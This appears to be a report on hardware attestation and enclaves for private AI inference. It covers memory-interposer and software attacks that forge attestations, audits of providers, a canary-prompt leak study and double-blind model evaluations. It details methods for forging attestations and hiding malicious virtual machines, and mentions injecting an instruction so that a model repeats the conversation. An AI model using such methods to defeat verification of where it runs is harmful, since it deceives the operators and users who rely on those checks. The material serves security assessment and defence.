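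The chip maker also decides which keys count as genuine. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who can certify a new key can produce a valid report for any measurement without a chip. The hospital therefore relies on the people who guard the maker's keys as well as on the maker's engineers.

Finally, the maker has to withdraw certificates promptly when a key leaks. Someone has to report the leak first, so if a thief extracts a key and tells nobody, the certificate stays valid. Sakurai warns that even after a report, the maker may take a while to act. According to Unmitigated Risk, researchers found in 2022 that machines with flaws in Intel's enclaves still had "trusted" status months after the flaws became public.

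Some secrets can't be replaced. In March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted a root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for consumer devices. The key depends on values burned into the chip, so no update can change it. Nobody has shown the same attack on Intel's current server chips.

### Would cheating take two companies?

Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that faking an attestation would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to conspire. The cloud provider controls the server but doesn't have the signing key. The chip maker could certify a false key but never handles the hospital's prompts. It would also risk its sales to every other customer by helping one of them cheat. This argument is fairly strong as long as the companies are separate and nobody can force them to cooperate.

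A hardware report can't rule out cheating by Apple in its own data centres, because Apple also makes the chips there and could sign a false report without asking anyone. The transparency log wouldn't expose this, because the false report could give the measurement of an honest software version that is in the log. Users are protected mostly because many employees might have to take part in the deception, and because Apple's relay makes it hard to pick out one person's requests. Apple's rule for its new servers at Google directly addresses this problem by requiring at least two independent vendors.

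Google is in a similar position when it runs its own models on TPUs, the AI chips it designs. Even if another company makes the main processor, the customer depends on Google for the chip that does most of the computation.

A separate verifier helps with part of this. Intel sells a service called Trust Authority that checks attestations independently of the cloud provider, so the provider no longer checks its own servers. If the server uses an Intel chip, though, the hospital then relies on Intel both to make the chip and to check its attestation.

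Governments can also force companies to cooperate. Gloria Z thinks secret backdoors become plausible once national security or trillions of dollars are at stake, and that parties to an AI treaty probably couldn't accept chips from only one country. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Apple and Google are all American, so a German hospital that worries about the US government gains little by dividing its trust among them.

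### Attacks on the memory

Even an honest chip maker can't stop someone from opening the server. The memory sits on separate modules next to the processor, and an attacker can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket. The processor encrypts what it stores there, in simplified form, as

`stored value = Enc_k(address, data)`

Encrypting the same data at the same address with the same key always produces the same stored value. Someone who watches the memory can therefore recognise repeated values without knowing the key. The processor also can't check whether a stored value is the latest one, because an old value also decrypts correctly.

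Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger encryption. Intel gave this up to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, as *TEE.fail* explains (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026).

Four attacks in twelve months exploited these weaknesses. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, announced Battering RAM, and SecurityWeek reported on WireTap in *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Chuang and colleagues then extended WireTap to newer memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest attack. SGX is Intel's older type of enclave, for single programs instead of whole virtual machines.

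| Attack | Servers affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (October 2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys and signed false reports. On AMD, extracted a program's signing keys from an enclave |
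| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | $159 in parts | On TDX, read a protected virtual machine and gave a malicious one a trusted measurement |

All four also require control of the server's software, which a cloud provider already has. Earlier work had put the cost of monitoring a server's memory at about $170,000, so security teams could reasonably assume that only very well-funded attackers would be able to do it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

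TEE.fail does the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign reports for programs that ran with no protection. They also presented a confidential GPU's report from a different computer as their own. This let a web interface for a language model pass NVIDIA's check while its work ran outside any enclave. AMD's chips held up somewhat better because AMD, unlike Intel, does not keep its attestation keys in main memory.

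### The chip makers' replies

Intel and AMD both responded that they do not promise protection against physical attacks. Intel (2025) said, as its engineers had written in 2021, that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says it plans no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

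Companies sometimes release fixes for attacks they consider out of scope. In December 2025 AMD did so for another attack that needs physical access, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls the fixes an extra layer of defence. TEE.fail may not be fixable this way, because Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in existing processors. Intel recommends a stronger memory mode on its newer server chips against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that DDRop can still forge a malicious machine's measurement in that mode, although the mode protects other customers' machines from tampering.

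Researchers who build attestation for AI often also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving properties of large models, excludes memory interposers and swapped GPUs.

The makers' position makes sense for a bank that trusts its cloud provider's guards and fears hackers, but it fits badly with the promise that even the provider can't read the data. Chuang and colleagues point out that server enclaves rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator.

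### Attacks that need only software

An operator doesn't always need to open the server. AMD's chips derive their version-dependent signing keys from a chain of hashes:

`s_(i-1) = H(s_i)`

The chain starts at the root secret, s_255, and roughly speaking, firmware version i receives s_i. Version 10 can compute the secrets for versions 9 and below, but not for version 11, because nobody can run the hash backwards.

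Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root secret from an AMD EPYC "Milan" processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Anyone who has the root secret can compute the secret for every version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet, so the version number in a report from that chip can no longer be trusted.

AMD said it saw no need for action because the attack begins with a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware released since 2021 blocks this step. But an operator can reinstall the older firmware, extract the secret, and then sign reports as if the server were up to date. Enclaves are supposed to withstand this kind of operator, so AMD's reply doesn't seem to address the problem. The hospital's safest course is to refuse all reports from Milan processors.

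XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on newer AMD chips that can read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. In the forgery test, the team at ETH Zurich gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, and AMD's security processor signed the attestation report. The memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The attacker has to control the software that runs the virtual machines, the server's BIOS (its start-up firmware) and a device such as a graphics card, as a cloud provider does.

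AMD treats Mior as a flaw to fix. It lists security firmware dated August 12, but planned to give server makers the full platform update only in December, a month after the attack became public. The server makers then have to release their own versions, and operators have to install them. A customer who demanded the fixed version from the first day would probably find few servers running it.

Data can leak even when the chip's report is genuine. Unmitigated Risk describes TDXRay, in which researchers from UC San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a language model in an Intel TDX virtual machine. They did this without breaking any encryption. The host could see which parts of memory the program used as it split the text into tokens, and they worked out the words from that. The hospital's checks would all have correctly succeeded, because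 the chip was genuine and the approved program was running. *SKYFALL*, also from 2026, leaks data from protected virtual machines on AMD chips in a different way.

### Where the server is and who can open it

An attestation identifies the program and the chip, but not the server's location. The hospital needs evidence of where the server is and who looks after it to tell a guarded data centre from someone's garage. Intel says that customers should understand how the machines they trust are physically protected, and that owners can show which machines are theirs.

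The certificates from AMD, Intel and Sakurai described earlier let an owner vouch for its own machines. An owner can also cancel its certificate as soon as a server goes missing, without waiting for the chip maker. Two other schemes add more evidence:

- In Data Center Execution Assurance, the cloud provider certifies a TPM linked to the server. Sakurai objects that this adds the TPM's own weaknesses, and that a signed statement from one takes 300 to 550 milliseconds.
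- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public register that matches chips to physical locations. Several independent organisations run it together and vote on each addition. Registering a machine can involve members visiting it in person and tamper-evident radio tags.

The register looks more useful to a hospital that distrusts the AI company, because the owner doesn't make the final decision. But it is slower and more expensive, and a visit shows only where the machine was that day.

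Checking AI chips requires the same evidence. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't show where a GPU is. It proposes recognising an individual GPU by small differences in its memory timing and combining that timing pattern with the GPU's position on the network, without using the maker's keys.

A locked data centre doesn't guarantee that the hardware can be trusted either. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several possible attackers: technicians with access to the racks, people who tamper with a server during delivery, and law enforcement agencies that compel access. KU Leuven says the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace, so an auditor who wants to vouch for a server would have to track it from the factory onwards, using seals, cameras and visitor records. This is ordinary security work, and a chip's signature can't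 confirm that it was done.

### Who can find these flaws

Universities found most of the flaws described here. They can usually afford the equipment, but they also need servers they are free to take apart or reprogram. Someone who rents a virtual machine can't install an interposer or change the BIOS. Even specialists run into this limit. The Mior team tested one recent AMD processor and considers two older generations potentially affected, but it couldn't test them because it had no machine from those generations with a BIOS it could change.

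Hardware that isn't for sale is even harder to test. Apple lets researchers download its server software, but a laboratory can't buy one of its Private Cloud Compute servers and put probes on it. Outsiders have therefore tested Intel's and AMD's chips far more thoroughly than Apple's servers, so a shorter list of known flaws in Apple's servers would be weak evidence that they are safer.

The chip makers' own teams see the designs and can test a chip before it goes on sale, but they have a reason to make the results look good. Intel (2026) advertises that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities than Intel in its confidential computing firmware between 2023 and 2025. That could mean AMD's firmware is worse, or that AMD and outside researchers looked harder.

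Large cloud providers may be the best-placed testers, since they buy chips in huge numbers, employ specialists and can get a chipmaker's attention. Google and AMD reviewed AMD's security firmware together before SEV-SNP came out, and found several vulnerabilities. Google later discovered that AMD's processors could accept malicious microcode because the signature check was weak. AMD released a fix, and customers can confirm in the attestation report that it is installed. Google researchers also took part in DDRop, TDXRay and Skyfall. But Google sells cloud services and AI models, so a customer who distrusts Google can't rely on it to find every flaw that would help Google.

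Some governments presumably have similar skills and more legal power over chip makers. An intelligence agency that finds a way to forge attestations has good reason to keep it secret.

### Open designs

Outsiders could test more if they could read the designs. After AMD published part of its security firmware in 2023, researcher Tom Dohrmann found several flaws, including typing errors and missing checks on input. A careful reader can catch such mistakes quickly once the code is published.

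A few projects publish designs for the hardware itself. Gloria Z names OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and says some open designs are already in products such as Chromebooks. These designs mostly cover small security components, while the main processors and AI chips that run large models remain closed. An open design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and the factories and supply chains are still opaque. An inspector with access to them could help, but everyone else would have to trust the inspector.

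Independent testing of physical security has a longer history for smaller devices. In the late 1990s IBM sold the 4758, a secure computer on a card that erased its keys if someone tried to open or drill into it. It was certified at Level 4 of the US government standard FIPS 140-1. AI servers could in principle be tested in a similar way, but a server full of hot, replaceable parts is much harder to seal than a card, and today's server enclaves would fail any test that included an attack with a $159 interposer.

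### What if the signatures themselves fail?

Attestations use the same kinds of digital signature as the rest of the internet. AMD's chips sign with ECDSA, a common method based on elliptic curves, and the Intel keys that TEE.fail extracted were also ECDSA keys. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge ECDSA signatures, and so could anyone who found a serious mathematical weakness in the method. The US government has published standards for post-quantum signatures, which should resist quantum computers.

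Someone who learned to forge a chip maker's signature could do far more damage than with any interposer. They could certify chips that don't exist without touching a server, and revoking individual chips would not stop them. Old attestations would also lose value as evidence, because anyone with the method could forge a backdated one.

To fix this, a chip maker would need a new root key, new certificates for the chips and new software for every customer that checks those certificates. Parts of a processor's start-up code are permanent, so some servers may never be able to switch completely.

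Intel claims to be the first CPU maker with "Post-Quantum Ready Cryptography" in its platforms, but it is unclear from the claim whether this includes the signatures on attestations. AMD's and NVIDIA's plans for their attestation signatures are even less clear. A customer buying servers now could ask all three companies when their attestations will have post-quantum signatures.

Protecting the hospital's prompts may be more urgent than preventing forged signatures. An eavesdropper can record encrypted prompts today and read them years later if the method for agreeing on the encryption key turns out to be weak, even if every attestation was genuine at the time. Forged signatures can fool the hospital only after someone learns to forge them.

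## What did people find when they checked real systems?

Most people who examined working AI services in 2026 read the software, requested attestations from servers, or sent prompts and watched what happened to those prompts, without examining the chips themselves. The problems they found were mostly in the programs and settings around the hardware. Outsiders could have seen some of these problems months before anyone exploited them.

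### WhatsApp before launch

Before Meta launched Private Processing for WhatsApp, it hired Trail of Bits to look for security flaws. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues. Eight were high-severity, meaning an attacker might have been able to bypass the privacy guarantees. Meta fully fixed 16 issues and partly fixed four before launch. It chose not to fix the rest, which were all low-severity or informational, and the full audit, published in April 2026, gives Meta's reasons for each.

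Two of the flaws involved unmeasured inputs, which are data that a server loads but does not include in its measurement. The first was a set of configuration files that the server read after computing its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used a setting in these files to load extra code, such as code that copied every message to another server, and users' phones would still have received the approved measurement. Meta now validates these settings strictly and rejects the dangerous ones.

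The second was a set of tables that list the machine's hardware for the operating system. The host supplies them, so someone who controlled the host could have listed a fake device and used it to access the enclave's memory. Meta wrote a new start-up program that verifies the tables, and any tampering with them now changes the measurement.

WhatsApp also made a mistake with patch levels, the version numbers of AMD's security firmware. It checked that the firmware was recent enough, but took the number from the attestation report, where the firmware reports its own version. Firmware that an attacker had compromised could report a false version number and pass the check. WhatsApp now takes the number from AMD's certificate for the signing key, which the firmware can't alter. Shen and Qin's attack on Milan processors would defeat this check too.

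Finally, phones could not check whether a report was fresh, because reports contained neither a timestamp nor a nonce from the phone. Someone who broke into one enclave once could have kept its report and connection keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and shown the same report to WhatsApp users indefinitely. Meta responded by adding the phone's TLS nonce to every report.

Trail of Bits says Meta's fix ties each report to a specific connection, but the relay attack by Sardar and colleagues, which SC Media covered three months after the audit came out, shows that it doesn't do so reliably. The auditors had recommended a stronger method, tying the report to a value computed from the record of the handshake, but Meta chose the simpler fix.

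An outsider who took the WhatsApp app apart might have noticed the missing nonce and the misplaced trust in the version number, since the app performs those checks. The configuration files and hardware tables were on Meta's side, so finding the flaws in them required access from Meta. The auditors say Meta could have caught many of the issues itself through negative testing, which means deliberately feeding a system bad data or making one of its parts misbehave. They expect other companies to repeat these flaws, though they don't consider them a failure of enclaves in general.

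### Successful checks on the wrong computation

In *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, Kang's group audited six enclave-based systems for running AI models and identified nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, verification succeeds even though the server runs a different model than the user approved. In others, nobody checks the generation settings, which can include the maximum answer length, so a provider could save money by cutting answers short. Some systems also lack evidence that the processor and the GPU took part in the same computation, the kind of gap that Chuang and colleagues exploited.

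*Is private inference real yet?* reports that on May 5, 2026, a client program asked the provider NEAR AI for the model DeepSeek-V3.1, and the service substituted Qwen3.5-122B without saying so. The client caught this by comparing the model's name in the evidence with the name it had requested. NEAR AI may have retired the older model and redirected requests for it, but a customer whose software didn't compare the names would have seen a valid attestation and an answer from the wrong model.

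### What volunteers can read

Volunteers do much of the public checking of the smaller enclave-based services. They read the open-source code, compare it with the attestations, and look for ways the operator could change what runs, or what the software can reach, without the change showing in the attestation. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, knows of only one professional audit of the software on which NEAR AI, Phala and Venice build, which the firm zkSecurity did in 2025 on a shared component called dstack. Miller knows of no private inference provider whose bug bounty covers the service.

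Miller also runs the registry that recorded the swapped model. In its May 2026 snapshot, only one of 22 entries passed every automated check it needed. The other 21 weren't necessarily unsafe, because some servers didn't answer in time and some models were no longer on offer. Passing didn't guarantee security either, since the entry that passed was a Venice model and a researcher later found a serious weakness in Venice's encryption.

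*Is private inference real yet?* also reports a flaw in its own tests. They use a verification program from Phala that reads signed results from NVIDIA's and Intel's checking services without verifying the signatures, so a forged result could pass.

The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, came close to preventing a break-in through its volunteer reviews. Since July, it has published a review of every software image that NEAR AI releases, dozens in all. NEAR AI serves its models with SGLang, an open-source program whose administrative functions are supposed to require a password. In August, teemoon reported that NEAR AI hadn't set one. In September, it reported that only NEAR AI's own proxy, a program that filters incoming requests, blocked outside access to those functions.

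Between November 6 and 8, an attacker used a bug in the proxy to reach one of the functions and ran malicious code inside the enclave. Miller notes that the hardware worked correctly throughout. The server had loaded the approved software, which contained a vulnerability.

On its page about the incident, the company says its reviews "recorded the open door and missed both steps of the chain". The reviewers didn't notice that the function could run code, or that an outside request could get through the proxy. They might have found both by reading the two programs more closely or by trying to break in, though trying to break into a live service requires the company's permission.

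The case also shows that a good grade is little evidence that a system is free of bugs. In May, the registry had graded NEAR AI above Phala, provided that customers used a strict client, because NEAR AI publicly records every change to its approved software. Those records make it hard for NEAR AI to deceive its customers, but they don't stop a stranger from exploiting a publicly recorded mistake.

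### Four reviews that missed one flaw

Venice resells access to models that other companies run. In its encrypted mode, a program on the user's computer encrypts each prompt for an enclave that Phala operates, so Venice's own servers see only scrambled text. The enclave decrypts the prompt and forwards it to a second attested machine, which sends it on to the GPU. Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, reports on several days spent testing this arrangement with a program of his own that does the encrypting. Bednar verified the chain as far as the second machine and found several limits:

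- The first enclave runs a development version of its system software and compiles its code whenever it starts, so the attestation doesn't identify the exact program.
- The operator may be able to install a key for logging in as administrator, and the attestation doesn't reveal whether it has.
- Error logs could expose fragments of failed requests.
- The first enclave records whether the second passed its check, but on Venice's route it carries on even if the check fails.
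- The attestation covers neither the program that serves the model nor the weights.

Bednar still thinks the arrangement gives users much more evidence than an ordinary promise not to log. The list helps a hospital see which parts of "private inference" the attestation supports, but it omits a weakness that the researcher KTibow reported in November 2026.

The user sends a public key, and the enclave encrypts the answer with it so that only the user can read it. In the format Venice uses, the key is in the unencrypted part of the message, which Venice's server already rewrites in every request. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could therefore replace the key with their own and read the answers. KTibow added on X that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat everything said so far, which would expose the rest of the conversation. This is a weakness in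 the design, not evidence that anyone at either company read users' messages.

According to Miller, volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March and missed the flaw each time. Miller did one of the reviews and Bednar did two.

The reviewers' method probably explains much of this. They were looking for ways to change the software without changing the attestation, and swapping the user's key changes no software. The measurements are still correct and the signatures valid. The enclave still runs its public code, which encrypts the answer for whichever key arrives with the request. When explaining the system, Bednar mentions that the user sends a key for the response, but doesn't consider who could replace it on the way.

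KTibow has written a series of blog posts tracing which provider serves the models that other services resell. Someone who follows a request from one company to the next is more likely to notice what each company can alter.

The number of reviews therefore gave false comfort. If each reviewer had an independent 50% chance of spotting the flaw, the chance that all four would miss it would be

`0.5^4 ≈ 6%`

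But the reviews weren't independent. They covered the same code, the reviewers probably asked similar questions about it, and two of the reviews had the same author. A customer who wants more assurance would do better to pay for one review that follows the messages than for a fifth that follows the measurements.

### Two million prompts with fake secrets

An outsider can also test a privacy promise without attestation or source code. HD Moore, who leads research at the security company Dragos, ran such a test from July to November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the team sent about two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are fake secrets that trigger an alarm when someone uses them.

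The tokens included unique web links and working passwords for empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each one appeared only in one prompt, so anyone who tried it must have obtained that prompt. The team could then look up the model, route and privacy setting used for that prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes how the team also used image links and deliberately faulty requests to find out which companies handled a prompt on its way. The team traced about 2,000 routes, several hundred of which passed through a system it couldn't identify.

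The most serious finding was that attackers were stealing data from at least three companies that run models for others. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, although the earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest case, the attacker took every request the team sent during a few short periods in late October, about 200 in all. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attacker copied them as they entered the provider's systems.

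In the two other cases, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention flag, which tells the provider to discard prompts after use. The flag can't protect prompts from a thief who copies them on arrival. Encrypting prompts for an attested enclave should help, because a thief who copied them before they reached the enclave would get only encrypted text.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On an open marketplace for AI services, people offered models at the lowest price, switched on request logging and read the requests they received. One of them, on a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on a test server. A routing company had been sending some of its customers' traffic to this marketplace without telling them. It told Dragos it had stopped.

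Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the prompts marked as zero data retention or no data collection. An opened link is weaker evidence than a used password, because a service may have a legitimate reason to fetch an image or scan a link for malware. In one case, though, somebody posted a link in a chat on the workplace app Feishu 24 days after the prompt containing it was sent, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so KBY Technologies concludes that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the prompt.

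### How the companies responded

Many of these prompts had gone through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to a large pool of providers. On November 22, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero data retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's offering of one model). It found no sign of a breach of its own systems.

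OpenRouter removed the label from some of the 125 endpoints only as a precaution, so not all of them are proven violations. It says it will run similar tests regularly, check whether providers forward requests to third parties, and require validation before it restores the label. Before this, the label evidently depended at least partly on what providers said about themselves.

OpenRouter hadn't named the three providers as of December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). They may not be the same three where Dragos found thieves.

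Other companies confirmed some of these findings. Kang notes that Notion, which makes note-taking and document software, disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contract for zero data retention. A hospital that relies on such a contract is in the same position. The provider Together published a notice about prompts that leaked in June and July.

MiniMax's security system had saved and opened links from prompts. On November 24, the company said it had switched the system off on the affected routes and deleted the links. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a digest in Chinese, says MiniMax found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it examined. Customers can't check that statement. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious and advised users of three of those models to treat any secrets they had sent as exposed.

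### What a planted secret can't reveal

A hospital could run a small version of this test itself, and Dragos recommends that developers do so. Suppose a thief copies a share p of the requests and tries the secrets in a share q of those copies. If the thefts are independent of each other, the chance that n planted secrets raise at least one alarm is

`P = 1 − (1 − p × q)^n`

If p is 2% and q is 50%, planting 300 secrets would give a 95% chance of an alarm. But the thefts may be bunched, as they were in October, so the hospital would have to spread its test over weeks or months. It would also want to disguise the secrets well, because a thief who recognises them will leave them alone.

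If q is zero, P is zero no matter how many secrets the hospital plants. A provider that stores every prompt but never tries the passwords in them would pass this test, as would one that uses the prompts only to train a model. The campaign was good at catching careless or greedy people, but it can't show that a provider keeps nothing. The providers in which Dragos found no theft may have escaped detection only because nobody used the stolen secrets.

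### Phala

The planted secrets also exposed a breach at Phala, a provider that relies entirely on enclaves. According to Miller, OpenRouter apparently removed Phala, along with Atlas Cloud and GMI Cloud, and Phala's enclaves should have stopped the attack that Moore's campaign uncovered. But the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker also had to get past Phala's outer defences, and did so through a monitoring dashboard that was never inside an enclave.

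Outsiders had warned about settings like this. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported that some of Phala's customer traffic passed through software left in development mode. In May, *Is private inference real yet?* reported that Phala's own models started from a development version of the operating system, which allowed the operator to log in remotely. It added that Phala only had to switch to an existing production version without remote login. These settings may differ from the one behind the breach, but they suggest that Phala often ran customers' requests on software meant for testing.

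Phala lost most of its traffic because of the incident. OpenRouter had been sending it about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and sent none after November 11.

One of the three removed companies used enclaves, a high share given that such services carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. But three companies are too few to show that enclaves make a service less safe, and Phala's attacker succeeded only because the enclave wasn't protecting the requests. The result does show that a customer can't treat the word "enclave" in a provider's advertising as evidence. The customer's software has to check the attestation and reject a machine in developer mode.

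### What each kind of access made it possible to find

| Access | Who had it | What they could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's cooperation before launch | Trail of Bits | Flaws in what the system measures and checks, before anyone could exploit them | Mistakes in later versions and in how staff configure live servers |
| Public code and attestations | teemoon, Bednar, Miller, KTibow | Risky settings on live services and weaknesses in the design | Whether anyone has exploited them, and bugs that appear only under attack |
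| An ordinary customer account | Moore's team | Thefts and broken promises, even at companies that publish nothing | Stored prompts that nobody uses, and how a thief got in |
| Internal logs and servers | Phala, NEAR AI, MiniMax | The cause of an incident and the data involved | Thefts that leave no trace in the logs, or that nobody looks for |

More access didn't always mean better results. The three companies could inspect their own servers at any time but didn't notice the thieves that Dragos, an outsider, found using fake passwords. But Dragos couldn't tell from the fake passwords which server had leaked or why. In Phala's case, the public evidence showed that something was wrong months earlier, and the planted secrets showed that somebody had taken advantage of it, but Phala had to investigate to identify the dashboard.

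An auditor like Trail of Bits could probably have found the developer mode in an afternoon if Phala had asked one to examine the live servers. Few of the smaller providers have paid for that kind of audit.

Published evidence also helps after something has gone wrong. NEAR AI keeps its server configurations in a public archive with a history of changes, so anyone can confirm that the password was missing and see when the company fixed it. MiniMax and Fireworks AI have no equivalent record of what their systems did with customers' prompts. Their customers learned of the problem from a security researcher or from the company itself, and they have to accept the company's account of its extent.

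## Can an outside evaluator test a secret model with secret questions?

Moore's team could put fake passwords in its prompts because it lost nothing when somebody stole them. An outside evaluator, an organisation that tests other companies' models, has more to lose because its prompts are test questions. If the questions get into a later model's training data, that model may score well only because it has seen them before. Researchers call this benchmark contamination, a benchmark being a standard set of test questions. Trask and colleagues cite one team that found strong evidence of leaked questions in about half of 31 models, and another that found contamination inflates scores more in larger models.

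An evaluator who uses a company's ordinary API lets the company read the questions. The company can promise not to log them, but the evaluator, like the hospital, can't check that promise. If the weights are public, the evaluator can download the model and test it in private. Companies with secret weights rarely allow this, since a copy could reach a competitor or a criminal. Some evaluators get direct access for tests that need it, such as examining a model's internal activity, but Trask and colleagues know of no outsider who has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model just to keep a benchmark secret. So evaluators usually accept the risk that the company will log their questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing works only if both sides can keep their secrets, and that current methods are particularly bad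 at protecting the evaluator's.

An enclave could hold the model and the questions together, out of sight of both sides. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires put a short public program in an enclave, check its measurement and send in their balances. The program outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down.

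This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. But in a model test, the developer's code for running the model may contain trade secrets, and the evaluator's code may reveal what the test is looking for. Each side therefore has to let the other's code access its secret without being able to read all of that code. The developer's code might leak the questions, and the evaluator's code might leak the weights.

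### How a double-blind evaluation works

The solution that Trask and colleagues propose relies on the fact that even secret code consists mostly of ordinary operations from public libraries, such as adding two lists of numbers. A developer's secret is how it combines these operations. Each side may therefore black out parts of its code, as long as a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list of harmless ones, called an allowlist:

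`accept the hidden code only if F ⊆ L`

F is the set of functions the hidden code calls, L is the allowlist, and F ⊆ L means that every function in F must also be in L. This rule allows a hidden line that multiplies two matrices but rejects one that opens a network connection. Someone still has to confirm that no function on the list can send data out, alone or in combination with others.

The whole procedure has seven steps:

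1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code for the test, and the two agree to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave with a GPU and pays for it. The enclave loads PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined that manages the exchange. Whoever started the enclave can switch it off, but has no other special power over it.
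3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it independently.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its model or questions for the other to practise with.
5. Both upload their real files and their code, with any secret parts blacked out.
6. Each reads what it can of the other's code, sees the tool's signed confirmation about the rest, and approves or refuses.
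7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side, or sides, they chose beforehand.

The real files are in the enclave before the two sides have finished reading each other's code. Both sides therefore depend on PySyft to hold the files back until step 7, and a bug in it could expose them. The public may also never hear about a bad result if only the developer receives it.

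### The 2026 pilots

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first two uses of this method to test a company's secret model, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a non-profit research institute that works on auditing AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite first, followed by the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. For each language, AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. AVERI used prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own secret prompts, designed to get the model to produce content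 that would be harmful in Singapore.

AVERI's test ran on a single Google Cloud machine with an Intel TDX processor and one NVIDIA H100. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its own staff judged. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. Hiding the answers is necessary because an answer often reveals the question.

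Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilots are evidence about the procedure, not the model's safety. Google also risked less than the phrase "frontier-class" suggests. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of the model to June 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* lists results from July 2026 for two newer models in the same line. Google might be more hesitant to put its most valuable model through the same process.

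### What AVERI accepted on trust

The allowlist is supposed to make hidden code safe, but in the pilots it didn't cover all of Google's code. Google's software for running Gemini uses some proprietary functions, and replacing them with public ones would have taken more engineering than the team thought the project could support. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and the tool couldn't check all of it against the allowlist. Trask and colleagues say AVERI knew this and accepted the overall arrangement.

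AVERI therefore had to trust that the unread code didn't copy its prompts. The model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, so it didn't need a network connection to receive prompts. That is somewhat reassuring, but the server could still have had one. If the public software around the server blocked all other outgoing traffic, the unread code would pose much less risk. The paper doesn't describe such a block for the pilots.

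AVERI also couldn't rebuild the operating system that runs in the enclave. Google publishes the system's source code and reference values, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build takes private signing keys as inputs, so nobody without the keys can produce an identical copy and confirm the measurement.

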